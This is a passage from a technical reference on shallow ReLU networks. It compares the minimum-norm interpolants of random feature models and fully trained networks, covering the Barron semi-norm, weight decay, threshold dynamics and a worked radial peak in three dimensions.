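| [−1, 1] | 1 − 2.14x² + 1.14x³ | 0.61 | −0.86 |
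| [−2, 2] | 1 − 1.57x² + 0.57x³ | 0.68 | −1.24 |
| [−3, 3] | 1 − 1.52x² + 0.52x³ | 0.68 | −1.42 |
| Free straight line | 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5x³ | 0.69 | −1.5 |

The free-line formula is accurate within the range of the data once the thresholds extend well past that range. The error is larger outside it. If the thresholds cover only the range of the data, the error is noticeable everywhere.

The same set-up shows how much a random start matters. With thresholds on [−2, 2], the minimum of E[a²] is 27.4, so the outer weights that fit the labels have a typical size of √27.4/m. For 12,000 neurons this is 0.0004, about a thirtieth of the He starting size of 0.013. If a0 has the He size, the initial function has a standard deviation of 1.26 at x = 0.5, which is larger than the peak. Training removes most of this variation, because the initial function is smooth and its values at three points nearly determine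 it nearby. The trained function has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.085 at x = 0.5. At x = 2, where no data constrain it, the standard deviation is 0.47. These standard deviations do not shrink as the network gets wider. If the inner weights and biases also shrink like 1/√m, as in Xavier initialization, the variance that remains after training falls like 1/m.

### Thresholds that are not uniform

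When ζ varies, f″ is ζ times a straight line between neighbouring data points, and the pieces are no longer cubics. For the three points, any ζ that is symmetric around 0, and a free line, the solution on [0, 1] is

f(x) = 1 − C ∫₀ˣ (x − t)(1 − t) ζ(t) dt, with 1/C = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)² ζ(t) dt

The second derivative at the tip is −Cζ(0), so more thresholds near the origin give a sharper peak.

Standard initial distributions have far fewer thresholds away from the origin. Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, computed the densities. If w and b are independent Gaussians with variances σ_w² and σ_b², the thresholds follow a Cauchy distribution, whose density falls like 1/x². The weighted density falls faster, because distant thresholds mostly belong to neurons with small w. Jin and Montúfar give it as

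ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + x²σ_w²)²)

which falls like 1/x⁴.

If instead w is uniform on [−A, A] and b is uniform on [−B, B], ζ is constant up to |x| = B/A and then also falls like 1/x⁴. Only half of the thresholds lie in the constant region. PyTorch's default layers draw weights and biases from the same uniform range, so A = B and ζ is constant on [−1, 1]. This is one reason for the common advice to scale inputs to that interval.

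The formula above gives the following peaks:

| Inner weights and biases | ζ(x), up to a constant | f″(0) | f(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, equal ranges | 1 on [−1, 1] | −3 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian, variances 1 and 1 | 1/(1 + x²)² | −3.5 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian, variances 1 and 0.1 | 1/(0.1 + x²)² | −5.9 | 0.59 |

Shrinking the bias variance further would bring the curve closer to the tent, but its tip would stay rounded for any variance above zero. Jin and Montúfar plot the same effect on other data. Their solutions curve most where ζ peaks and are nearly straight where it is small.

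They also prove that a suitable joint distribution of w and b can produce any positive penalty 1/ζ for which ζ has a finite integral. One could therefore place thresholds where one expects sharp features, though this requires knowing the features' locations in advance.

### Networks of finite width

A network of finite width is still piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the bends. For the three data points, with 12,000 neurons and thresholds uniform on [−2, 2], about 6,000 bends lie between −1 and 1. The slope falls by 2.86 over that interval, an average of about 0.0005 per bend, so a plot would look smooth. As the width grows, the function and its slope approach those of the spline, but its second derivative does not approach the spline's.

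Williams and colleagues fitted ten samples of a square wave by training only the outer weights, and the network approached the cubic spline as they added neurons. Jin and Montúfar found that the largest gap between the network and the spline shrank like 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, which is the rate given by their theorem. They then added the steep line 10x + 10 to their five labels without subtracting it again. The gap stopped shrinking at about 1,280 neurons, because fitting the line added to the norm being minimized and the limit was no longer quite the spline.

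Narrow networks can behave much worse. Three points that do not lie on a line need at least one threshold between the outer two, and a random draw of a few neurons may not include one. When there are barely enough neurons to interpolate, the outer weights can become very large. If neuron 2 in the first section's three-neuron example switched on at 0.95 instead of 0.5, it would output only 0.05 at x = 1. Its outer weight would have to be −30, and f would reach 1.48 just before the data point there. An error of 0.1 in the last label would change that weight by 2.

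With more neurons than data points, the minimum-norm solution can avoid such weights by spreading the work. With fewer, the model cannot fit every label and averages out some of the noise. The test error therefore tends to peak where the number of features equals the number of data points. Hastie and colleagues derive the peak exactly for a simpler model, linear regression on m independent features of equal variance. The labels are a linear function of the features, whose weights have squared length r², plus noise of variance s². When m and n are both large, the test error above the noise level is

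s² m/(n − m) for m < n

r²(1 − n/m) + s² n/(m − n) for m > n

Both noise terms become infinite at m = n. With r² = 5 and s² = 1, the error is 9 at m = 0.9n, 10.5 at m = 1.1n and 3.5 at m = 2n. As m grows further, the error rises back towards 5, the error from always predicting zero.

The location and cause of the peak carry over to random features better than the rest of the curve does. When features are independent, the minimum-norm solution of a very wide model spreads its weight over so many unrelated features that it shrinks to zero. ReLU features with neighbouring thresholds are nearly identical, so extra neurons bring the function closer to the spline instead. Hastie and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for some random nonlinear features, such as a shifted absolute value of a random projection, but their condition excludes the ReLU.

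Weight decay flattens the peak by stopping the outer weights from growing to fit noise. In the linear model, the best amount of weight decay beats the minimum-norm interpolant at every ratio of m to n.

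## What fully trained networks prefer

If training moves the inner weights and weight decay acts on both layers, the penalty on a function of one input is the total change in its slope rather than its squared curvature. This penalty is lower for the tent 1 − |x| than for the cubic spline through the same three data points, (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### Rescaling a neuron

The ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0. One can therefore multiply a neuron's w_i and b_i by c and divide its a_i by c without changing its output or its threshold. Only its weight-decay cost changes:

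½(a_i²/c² + c²|w_i|²) = |a_i||w_i| + ½(|a_i|/c − c|w_i|)²

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when c² = |a_i|/|w_i|, which makes the neuron's weights in the two layers equal in size. The third neuron in the first section's example has a = −0.5, w = −2 and b = −1, so (a² + w²)/2 is 2.125. Rescaling with c = 0.5 gives a = −1, w = −1 and b = −0.5. The neuron still computes the same function, with its threshold at −0.5, but (a² + w²)/2 falls to 1.

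At a minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron must already have this balanced form, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty and leave the fit unchanged. Weight decay on both layers is thus equivalent to a penalty on

Σ |a_i||w_i|

The Barron semi-norm of f is the smallest value of this sum over all networks that represent f or come arbitrarily close to it. *Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2022) defines it with a factor of ½ in front of the squares. Park and colleagues omit the factor from their general definition, but their formula for one input matches the version with the factor.

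A random feature model cannot rescale its neurons because its w_i are frozen, so its penalty stays quadratic in the outer weights. Suppose the slope must change by 2 near some point and every neuron has |w| = 1. One neuron with a = 2 contributes 4 to Σ a_i², while ten neurons with a = 0.2 and almost the same threshold contribute 0.4 in total. The random feature model can therefore lower its penalty by spreading a bend over many neurons. Under Σ |a_i||w_i|, the single neuron and the group of ten both contribute 2, so one sharp bend has the same penalty as many small ones.

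### The total change of slope

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, turned this cost into a formula for functions of one input. Rescale every neuron so that |w| = 1. Let r(c) be the total outer weight of the neurons that have threshold c and are on to its right, and l(c) the same for neurons that are on to its left. Then

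f″(c) = r(c) + l(c)

f′(+∞) = ∫ r(c) dc and f′(−∞) = −∫ l(c) dc

cost = ∫ (|r(c)| + |l(c)|) dc

The sum |r| + |l| is at least |r + l| and at least |r − l|. The cost is therefore at least ∫ |f″| and at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these bounds is always attainable:

Barron semi-norm of f = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral of |f″| is the total change in slope, with each sharp bend contributing the size of its jump in slope. A network attains this value by splitting each bend between right-facing and left-facing neurons whose outer weights have the same sign. The proportions affect only the straight-line part of f, so one can usually choose them to get that part right without exceeding this value.

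The second term matters only for functions whose slope is never zero. The line ux has no curvature, so its first term is zero, but its second term is 2|u| because it takes two neurons to make the line. If f is level at any point, as at the top of a smooth peak, the first term is at least as large as the second.

For the three data points, the tent's slope goes from 1 to −1, so its penalty is 2. The two neurons in 1 − σ(x) − σ(−x) have exactly that penalty. The natural cubic spline's slope goes from 1.5 to −1.5, so its penalty is 3. The squared-curvature norm of the random feature model reverses the order, since it is 6 for the spline and infinite for the tent.

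No interpolant has a smaller total change in slope than the tent. An interpolant must rise by 1 between −1 and 0, so its slope is at least 1 somewhere on that interval. It must also fall by 1 between 0 and 1, so its slope is −1 or lower somewhere on that interval. The slope therefore changes by at least 2 in total. The tent is the only interpolant whose total change is exactly 2. A steeper slope anywhere would make the total larger, so the slope must be exactly 1 on the left interval and −1 on the right, and it cannot change outside the data either.

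### Data that many functions fit equally well

Joining neighbouring data points by straight segments always gives a minimiser, as Savarese and colleagues prove for any one-dimensional data set with suitable end slopes. It need not be the only one. Park and colleagues use the example of data that follow |x| wherever |x| ≥ 1, with nothing in between. The slope must go from −1 to 1 across the gap, so every interpolant costs at least 2. Every convex one costs exactly 2, since its slope never turns back. Three of them are

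- |x|, which reaches 0 at the origin,
- (1 + x²)/2 inside the gap, which reaches 0.5, and
- max(|x|, 1), which stays at 1.

Minimizing the Barron semi-norm thus allows any prediction between 0 and 1 at the origin. The tent does not have this ambiguity because its data points fix the slope on both sides of the bend. Four consecutive points that bend the same way are enough to create a tie between interpolants, because the slope can then change gradually or all at once on the middle interval.

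Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons to fit the same ten points, using a small weight decay of 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned visibly different functions, and the wider network rounded off some of the corners.

Penalising the biases breaks the tie. A neuron with threshold c has b = −cw, so including b in the penalty raises its cost from |a||w| to |a||w|√(1 + c²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the cost of a function is then

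∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

if the network also has a free straight line. They show that exactly one interpolant minimises it.

The reason is that the weight √(1 + x²) is a strictly convex function of position. In the gap of the |x| data, the interpolation conditions fix the total change of slope at 2 and its average position at 0. A single bend at 0 therefore has a smaller weighted total than any spread with the same average. Among the three functions above, the weighted total is 2 for |x|, 2.30 for the parabola and 2.83 for max(|x|, 1). Without the weight, the total would be 2 for all three.

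The unique minimiser is often, but not always, a sparsest interpolant, meaning one with the fewest bends. Boursier and Flammarion prove that it is a sparsest interpolant when the data have no run of six or more consecutive points that bend the same way, and they give a six-point counterexample for longer runs. Data from a piecewise linear function may well meet this condition, while densely sampled data from a parabola do not. The penalty also depends on the choice of origin, since it is larger for a bend far from x = 0 than for the same bend near it.

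Their experiment used 200 neurons and a weight decay of 10⁻³. With the biases included in the penalty, the trained function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the biases in the penalty, the thresholds scattered, one part of the curve became almost smooth, and an extra bend appeared at 0. When the initial weights were small, both versions gave sparse functions, so penalising the biases is not the only way to get them.

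### More than one input

With d inputs, each neuron bends f along a hyperplane. The Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along each axis, is zero away from these hyperplanes. Neuron i contributes a uniform density of a_i|w_i| to Δf on its hyperplane. Finding the smallest weight norm that can represent f requires recovering from Δf how much bending belongs to each hyperplane.

Savarese and colleagues considered a natural guess for the penalty, which adds up the sizes of all second derivatives and normalises for the volume. They showed that this guess fails because it gives some radial bumps a penalty of zero, although every network that represents them has a positive penalty.

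Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the right formula with the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes and is the basis of CT scanning. At each point x, Δf(x) collects the contributions of all hyperplanes through x. Undoing this operation takes a Radon transform and a further (d − 1)/2 powers of the Laplacian. For odd d and smooth f, the cost is therefore, up to a constant that depends on d,

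∫ |R{Δ^((d+1)/2) f}|

where R is the Radon transform and the integral runs over all hyperplanes. The formula assumes that the network has a free linear term. For d = 1 it reduces to ∫ |f″|. A definition by duality extends it to functions that are not smooth and to even d.

The formula takes d + 1 derivatives, so the norm depends increasingly on fine smoothness as the number of inputs d grows. With two or more inputs, a piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region generally has infinite norm, even though a network with one more hidden layer may represent it with small weights. Ongie and colleagues prove that this is not the norm of any kernel, so a random feature model cannot reproduce it, whatever distribution its inner weights come from.

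Wojtowytsch reports an error in how Ongie and colleagues decide which bumps (1 − |x|²)^k, set to zero outside the unit ball, have finite cost. They assume that a function whose absolute value integrates to 1 over the whole space integrates to at most 1 over every hyperplane. But if such a function is concentrated in a slab 0.01 thick, its integral over the hyperplane through the middle of the slab is about 100. According to Wojtowytsch, the finite-cost result still holds for odd d ≥ 3: the cost is finite whenever k ≥ (d + 1)/2, and at most 2d(d + 5) when k = (d + 5)/2. The error undermines the claim that bumps with smaller k have infinite cost, and also a lower bound on the cost of smoother bumps. It does not affect the formula for the norm.

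The minimum-norm fit can be a small network even though the norm allows infinite width. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) proves that if the data points do not all lie on one hyperplane, some minimiser consists of a linear function plus at most n − d − 1 ReLU neurons, where n is the number of data points and d is the input dimension. For the three points on a line (d = 1), the bound is one neuron, and the tent 1 + x − 2σ(x) uses one. In a random feature model, however, the minimum-norm interpolant generally uses every neuron.

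### What weight decay guarantees

One can calculate the effect of weight decay exactly for the three points. The objective is the loss from the first section, (1/6) Σ (f(x_j) − y_j)², plus λ times the Barron semi-norm. For any λ below 1/9, the minimiser is a tent with f(0) = 1 − 6λ and f(±1) = 3λ. With λ = 0.01, the peak falls to 0.94 and the ends rise to 0.03, but the tip stays sharp. As λ goes to zero, the function approaches 1 − |x|.

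Theorem 2.1 of Park and colleagues is a general version of this limit. The n data points come from a distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the labels come without noise from a function f* with a finite Barron semi-norm. The width m and the penalty λ change with n so that

λ → 0, m → ∞, 1/(λm) → 0, and log n/(λ√n) → 0

If the network reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss for every n, its function approaches one with the smallest Barron semi-norm among all functions that agree with f* wherever the distribution puts data. The convergence is uniform on bounded regions, including the gaps between the data, but the theorem gives no rate there. If several functions share the smallest semi-norm, different subsequences may approach different ones.

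The conditions on λ come from two errors. A network of m neurons can approximate the best interpolant with a squared error of order 1/m, and the loss on a sample of n points differs from the true loss by about log n/√n. If λ were smaller than either quantity, exploiting these errors could lower the loss by more than the larger norm would raise the penalty. For a fixed data set only the condition on m remains, and it can also be dropped if a finite network represents the target, as one does for the tent.

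The theorem has two main limits. First, it covers only networks that reach, or nearly reach, the global minimum, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere because the loss is not convex in the weights. Second, its conditions are far from those of many experiments. The quantity log n/(λ√n) should be small, but it is about 9,200 in some of the runs by Park and colleagues, which used 10,000 data points and λ = 10⁻⁵. Those runs show how training behaves where the theorem does not apply, so they do not test it.

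### How thresholds move during training

Gradient descent can produce sharp bends without any penalty, because the error at the data points moves the thresholds. Let ρ_j = f(x_j) − y_j be the error at point j. With very small steps and one input, a neuron's inner weights follow

dw/dt = −a Σ ρ_j x_j and db/dt = −a Σ ρ_j

where the sums run over the points at which the neuron is on, and where a constant factor sets the unit of time. Its threshold c = −b/w then moves at the speed

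dc/dt = (a/w) Σ ρ_j (1 + c x_j)

The speed jumps whenever the threshold crosses a data point, since that point joins or leaves the sum. The jump can trap the threshold.

Suppose a neuron has a = w = 1 and a threshold c near 0, with an error of 1 at x = 0 and an error of −0.5 at x = 1. When the threshold is just left of 0, the neuron is on at both points and dc/dt = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the threshold moves right. When it is just right of 0, the neuron is on only at x = 1 and dc/dt = −0.5, so the threshold moves back left. The threshold therefore stays at the data point x = 0 as long as the errors keep this pattern. If a were −1, both velocities would change sign and the threshold would move away from the data point.

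Williams and colleagues show more generally that a data point attracts or repels thresholds when its error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted sum of the errors at the neighbouring points on one side. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* finds the same behaviour by analysing the loss. As a function of a single threshold, the loss consists of parabolas that meet at the data points. A threshold moving downhill can pass through a meeting point, get stuck there or turn back, depending on where the two parabolas have their minima.

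How far the thresholds get depends on the starting weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity

δ_i = a_i² − w_i² − b_i²

stays constant for every neuron. If δ_i is very negative, the outer weight is small next to the inner ones. The factor a/w is then small too, so the threshold barely moves and the outer weight does most of the fitting, much as in a random feature model. If δ_i is large and positive, the threshold moves easily. Williams and colleagues varied δ while fitting samples of a sine wave for 10,000 passes over the data. At one extreme, where only the outer weights changed, the fitted function was smooth. At the other, where only the inner weights changed, the thresholds gathered in clusters at the sample points and the function was close to straight segments.

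This explains why bends tend to end up at data points, where the straight-segment interpolant has them, but it does not prove that training ends at that interpolant. The attraction weakens as the errors shrink, so a network may fit the data before its thresholds reach the data points.

### Training without weight decay

Park and colleagues cite a theorem by Chizat and Bach about infinitely wide ReLU networks trained for classification with the logistic loss and no penalty. If training converges, the network's function approaches, up to scale, the one that separates the classes with the largest margin relative to its Barron semi-norm. No such general theorem can hold for regression with the squared loss.

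Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved this with a single neuron, f(x) = σ(w·x), trained from w = 0. Their data are three points with three inputs each:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The smallest weight vector that fits the data is (5, −1, 0). With γ = 5, gradient descent with very small steps instead ends at (5, −1, s), with s between −0.22 and −0.2. The second weight is positive early in training, which turns the neuron on at the third point, where the label is 0. The error there pushes the third weight below zero. Later the second weight turns negative and the neuron switches off at that point, so the third weight stays below zero.

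The final weights here are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest ones that fit the data. But Vardi and Shamir use the same family of examples to prove a much stronger result. If some function of the weights alone always picked out the interpolant that training finds, it would have to be constant except possibly at zero, so it could not single out that interpolant. The squared norm is still a rough guide, because the final weights are never more than twice as long as the shortest ones that fit. The proof relies on the ReLU being flat for negative inputs. For a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation, training from zero does find the shortest weights whenever it fits the data.

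Even with an outer weight added and both layers trained, a regularization function for one hidden ReLU neuron can capture only the balance between the layers, not the size of the weights. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms (2022)* contrasts this with one hidden leaky ReLU neuron, for which an explicit regularization function exists. The leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

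Stronger results are possible for special data. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, assume that the inputs are exactly perpendicular to each other and that the initial weights are very small. Training then goes through three phases:

1. The neurons turn towards a few directions while their weights stay close to zero.
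2. One group of neurons grows until it fits the positive labels.
3. Another group grows until it nearly fits the negative labels.

At that point the weights are close to an interpolant with the smallest sum of squares, and training converges to a solution near it. The network does not need more weights than data points. But requiring perpendicular inputs is a severe restriction, since there can be no more of them than input dimensions.

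The newest result, from *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relaxes this restriction to random inputs in very many dimensions, which are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Gradient descent with small but finite steps trains one or two neurons whose outer weights are fixed at ±1. When the inputs have equal variance in all d directions, the final weights lie, with high probability, at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm weights. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so training gets close to the minimum-norm solution but does not reach it. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n². With 100 data points and a million dimensions, the distance would be of order 0.01.

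In other cases training leads to the interpolant with the fewest bends, not the one with the smallest norm. Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2023 proof by Chistikov, Englert and Lazić of an example where the two differ and gradient descent finds the sparser one. They suggest that the two often coincide, which could explain the earlier belief that training converges to the minimum-norm interpolant.

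None of these theorems covers a wide network on a line with a gap in the data, so the evidence there comes from experiments. Park and colleagues fitted |x| at 30 points with |x| between 1 and 2, using 200 neurons, no weight decay and four optimisers. From small initial weights, all four produced something close to |x| in the gap, although any convex function would have had the same Barron semi-norm. A penalty on the biases also selects |x|. Boursier and Flammarion argue that the norm with biases better describes unpenalised training, because gradient descent treats b_i just like w_i, as the constant δ_i shows.

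A function can also have nearly the smallest norm while the weights that compute it do not. In a test with 31 inputs, Park and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, learned nearly the same function as plain gradient descent, but the weight-decay penalty on Adam's weights was about ten times as high.

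## The peak at the origin worked out for both models

When the input is three-dimensional, one can find both models' minimum-norm interpolants of a peak by hand. The interpolant must satisfy f(0) = 1 and f(x) = 0 wherever |x| ≥ 1, with no data in between. Wojtowytsch used a change of variables to solve this problem for the Barron semi-norm, which weight decay on both layers minimises. The same change of variables solves it for the random feature model, which minimises the squared outer weights.

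### From three inputs to one

The data are rotationally symmetric, so a rotationally symmetric solution exists. Averaging any minimiser over all rotations gives a function that still fits the data, and its semi-norm is no larger because the semi-norm is convex and unchanged by rotations. We therefore only need to look for a radial profile f(r), where r = |x|.

A rotationally symmetric network contains copies of each neuron pointing in every direction. The neurons that point along one unit vector ν add up to a function g of the single number ν·x, and the whole network is the average

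f(x) = average of g(ν·x) over all directions ν

As ν turns, ν·x takes values between −r and r. With three inputs it takes all of these values equally often, because slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal area, as Archimedes knew. An odd part of g would cancel in the average, so one can take g to be even. Then

f(r) = (1/r) ∫₀ʳ g(s) ds

g(s) = d/ds [s f(s)]

For a general number of inputs d, the average weights the value ν·x = rs by (1 − s²)^((d−3)/2). Wojtowytsch proves for odd d that f and the even function g have the same Barron semi-norm. The semi-norm of the peak is therefore ∫ |g″|, the total change in slope of the one-input function g.

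The data give three conditions on g. Because f(0) = 1, g(0) = 1. For all r ≥ 1, f(r) = 0, so the integral of g from 0 to r is zero. This means that g is zero beyond 1 and that its integral from 0 to 1 is zero.

The zero integral forces g below zero somewhere. For a point x far outside the ball, many directions ν are nearly perpendicular to x, and in those directions x falls on the positive centre of g. Only a negative part of g can cancel this. With more inputs the cancellation is more demanding, since g must also satisfy ∫₀¹ g(s) s^(2k) ds = 0 for every k from 0 to (d − 3)/2. (The preprint's lemma starts at k = 1, but its proof needs k = 0.)

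These conditions rule out the simplest candidate, the cone max(1 − |x|, 0). For this function, g(s) = 1 − 2s up to s = 1, where it jumps from −1 to 0. A finite semi-norm requires g to be continuous, so the cone's semi-norm is infinite. The jump comes from the cone's kink along the sphere |x| = 1. Each neuron bends f along a hyperplane, and a function with finite semi-norm can have kinks only on a countable collection of flat pieces. It therefore cannot have a kink along a sphere, so a rotationally symmetric solution can have a kink only at the origin.

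### The trained network's peak

Let g bend at points s between 0 and 1, and let m be the change in slope at each one. At s = 0, let m be the slope just to the right of the origin. The conditions become

- Σ m = 0, because g is level beyond 1,
- Σ s m = 1, because g(0) = 1, and
- Σ s² m = 0, because g integrates to zero.

The left half of g mirrors the right half, so the semi-norm is 2 Σ |m|.

A short argument gives the smallest possible value. Combining the three conditions,

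1 = Σ (s − s² − 1/8) m ≤ (1/8) Σ |m|

since s − s² − 1/8 never leaves the range from −1/8 to 1/8 when s is between 0 and 1. So Σ |m| is at least 8, and the semi-norm is at least 16. To reach 16, g may bend only where s − s² − 1/8 equals ±1/8, which happens at s = 0, 1/2 and 1. The three conditions then fix the slope changes at −3, 4 and −1. This gives

g(s) = 1 − 3s for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1/2, and s − 1 for 1/2 ≤ s ≤ 1

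f(r) = 1 − 1.5r for 0 ≤ r ≤ 1/2, and r/2 − 1 + 1/(2r) for 1/2 ≤ r ≤ 1

The peak is an exact cone out to r = 1/2. Beyond that, f equals (1 − r)²/(2r), which reaches zero at r = 1 with zero slope.

One can also write the solution neuron by neuron. Let A_c(r) be the average of σ(ν·x − c) over all directions, for a threshold c ≥ 0. With three inputs,

A_c(r) = (r − c)²/(4r) for r > c, and 0 for r ≤ c

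f = 1 − 6A₀ + 8A_(1/2) − 2A₁

The absolute values of the weights add up to 16, as they should. For r > 1, all three groups of neurons are active and their contributions add up to −1, which cancels the constant.

Wojtowytsch proves that this is the only rotationally symmetric minimiser. Any other minimiser must have this function as its average over rotations. Park and colleagues use the result to sharpen their limit theorem. If the networks reach the global minimum of the penalised loss, their rotational averages converge to this function, even if the networks do not converge to a single minimiser.

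The shape depends on f being zero far out as well as on the unit sphere. If the data require f = 0 only on the sphere |x| = 1, the solution is 1 − |x|. In three input dimensions it has a semi-norm of only 4, because g = 1 − 2|s| can keep falling as |s| grows. Wojtowytsch leaves open the intermediate case, where the zeros fill a shell of finite thickness.

### The random feature model's peak

The matching solution for the random feature model is this reference's own calculation. It assumes that

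- the inner weights have length one and point in all directions equally often,
- the thresholds are uniform on [−T, T], with T at least 1,
- the network is infinitely wide,
- the outer weights start at zero, and
- the constant b0 is free.

Under these assumptions gradient descent finds the interpolant with the smallest E[a²], where a is the rescaled outer weight of a neuron. Because E[a²] is strictly convex in a, it has a unique minimiser, which must be rotationally symmetric. The outer weight can therefore depend only on the threshold.

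Averaged over directions, neurons with thresholds c and −c produce the same function of r, apart from a constant. The cheapest choice gives them equal outer weights, which leads to

a(c) = 2T g″(c)

E[a²] = 2T ∫ g″(s)² ds

T scales the objective but does not change the solution. These outer weights already make f(0) = 1, so b0 is zero and leaving it out would change nothing.

Two published results support this step. Heiss and colleagues extended their one-input theorem to several inputs and proved that a wide random feature model penalises squared second derivatives along every direction. They also note that an output constant makes no difference in the limit. *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks* (Bach, 2023) analyses random features with the same unit directions and uniform thresholds. With one input, the squared norm in that model is 2T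 ∫ f″² plus terms that depend only on the values and slopes of f at ±T. Those terms vanish for g, which is zero beyond 1.

It remains to minimise the integral of g″² from 0 to 1. The conditions g(0) = 1, g(1) = 0 and ∫₀¹ g = 0 come from the data, as before. Two more, g′(0) = 0 and g′(1) = 0, are needed because a corner in g has infinite cost. The argument that gave the cubic spline for three data points applies here too, except that the condition on the integral makes the fourth derivative of g a constant instead of zero. So g(s) = 1 + As² + Bs³ + Cs⁴, with

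1 + A + B + C = 0

2A + 3B + 4C = 0

1 + A/3 + B/4 + C/5 = 0

The solution is A = −18, B = 32 and C = −15. Averaging over directions gives the peak:

g(s) = 1 − 18s² + 32s³ − 15s⁴

f(r) = 1 − 6r² + 8r³ − 3r⁴ = (1 − r)³(1 + 3r)

Bach's results for several inputs give a check that does not use g. With three inputs, the penalty on a function that vanishes outside the ball amounts to the integral of its squared third derivatives. Where there are no data, the minimiser must satisfy Δ³f = 0. The rotationally symmetric solutions of this equation are combinations of 1/r, r, 1, r², r³ and r⁴. The terms 1/r and r have infinite penalty because their third derivatives blow up too fast at the origin. For the penalty to stay finite at the edge, f and its first two derivatives must vanish at r = 1. These conditions and f(0) = 1 again give 1 − 6r² + 8r³ − 3r⁴.

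### The two peaks compared

| r | Trained network | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is largest, about 0.12, at r = 0.19. The random feature solution has slope −12r(1 − r)², so it is flat at the top and then falls faster than the cone. Its steepest slope is −1.78, at r = 1/3, while the cone's slope is −1.5. Beyond r = 0.83 the trained network's function is higher, but both are below 0.02 there.

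Each solution is the cheaper one in its own norm:

| | Trained network | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Barron semi-norm | 16 | 23.6 |
| E[a²], thresholds uniform on [−1, 1] | infinite | 768 |

The 23.6 is the total change in slope of the quartic g. Its slope falls from 0 to −3.94 at s = 0.24, rises to 1.95 at s = 0.82 and returns to 0 at s = 1. These changes add up to 11.8, and the mirror image doubles the total.

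Ongie and colleagues showed that the semi-norm of the smooth bump (1 − r²)⁴ is at most 48. The reduction to g gives its exact value, 27.0. The random feature model's rounded peak has a smaller norm than this bump when measured in the trained network's norm, but its norm is still almost 1.5 times that of the pointed peak.

### Why only one peak has a point

Near the origin, a neuron with a positive threshold c contributes nothing, since A_c(r) is zero until r reaches c. The slope at the tip therefore comes entirely from neurons with threshold zero, whose average contribution is the cone r/4. In the trained network's solution, these neurons have 6 of the 16 units of outer weight, so the slope at the tip is −6/4 = −1.5.

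In the random feature model, a spread-out set of neurons has to share the bending. If the total outer weight per unit of threshold is u(c), the neurons with thresholds between 0 and r contribute

∫₀ʳ u(c) (r − c)²/(4r) dc ≈ u(0) r²/12

for small r. This is quadratic in r, so the top is round. Here u(0) = −72, which gives the term −6r² in the solution. Neurons with thresholds within 0.01 of zero carry about 3% of the outer weight, and this share shrinks to nothing as the strip gets narrower.

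As with the tent in one dimension, a sharp peak requires a large squared norm. To copy the trained network's tip, the slope of g must change by 6 across thresholds between −δ and δ. With thresholds uniform on [−1, 1], this change alone adds at least 36/δ to E[a²]. At δ ≈ 0.047, that lower bound equals 768, the value of E[a²] for the entire rounded solution.

The rounding occurs for any number of inputs d, not just three. Bach shows that, on a ball, the functions with finite norm under these random features form a Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2, which roughly means that the squares of their derivatives up to that order have finite integrals. This makes their first derivatives continuous, so none of these functions can have a conical tip.

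The result depends on the thresholds having a spread-out density. If all biases are zero, the random feature model is linear along each ray from the origin, so its peak is pointed, but the model cannot fit the zeros. Heiss and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the thresholds have a density in each direction.

An intermediate case shows how the point emerges. Suppose a fraction q of the neurons have threshold exactly zero and the rest have thresholds uniform on [−1, 1]. Repeating the calculation with a finite cost for a corner in g at the origin gives a tip with slope

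f′(0) = −18q/(1 + 8q)

The peak is round when q = 0. If 1% of the neurons have threshold zero, the slope at the tip is −0.17, and if 10% do, it is −1. A model with frozen inner weights can therefore have a pointed peak if a nonzero fraction of its neurons have their thresholds exactly at the peak, which never happens when the thresholds are drawn from a continuous distribution.

A network of finite width has neither of these shapes exactly. With 12,000 random thresholds uniform on [−1, 1], the closest hyperplane typically passes within about 0.0001 of the origin. Inside that distance the random feature model is exactly linear, and farther out its many small bends blend into a rounded top. A finite network with several neurons at threshold zero has only finitely many directions, so its peak is a many-sided pyramid instead of a cone.

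Even at infinite width, the rounded peak is not perfectly smooth. Its r³ term makes the third derivative along any line through the origin jump from −48 to 48. This term comes from the data point at the origin. Bach's kernel for three inputs is

k(x, x′) = T²/6 + x·x′/6 + |x − x′|³/(96T)

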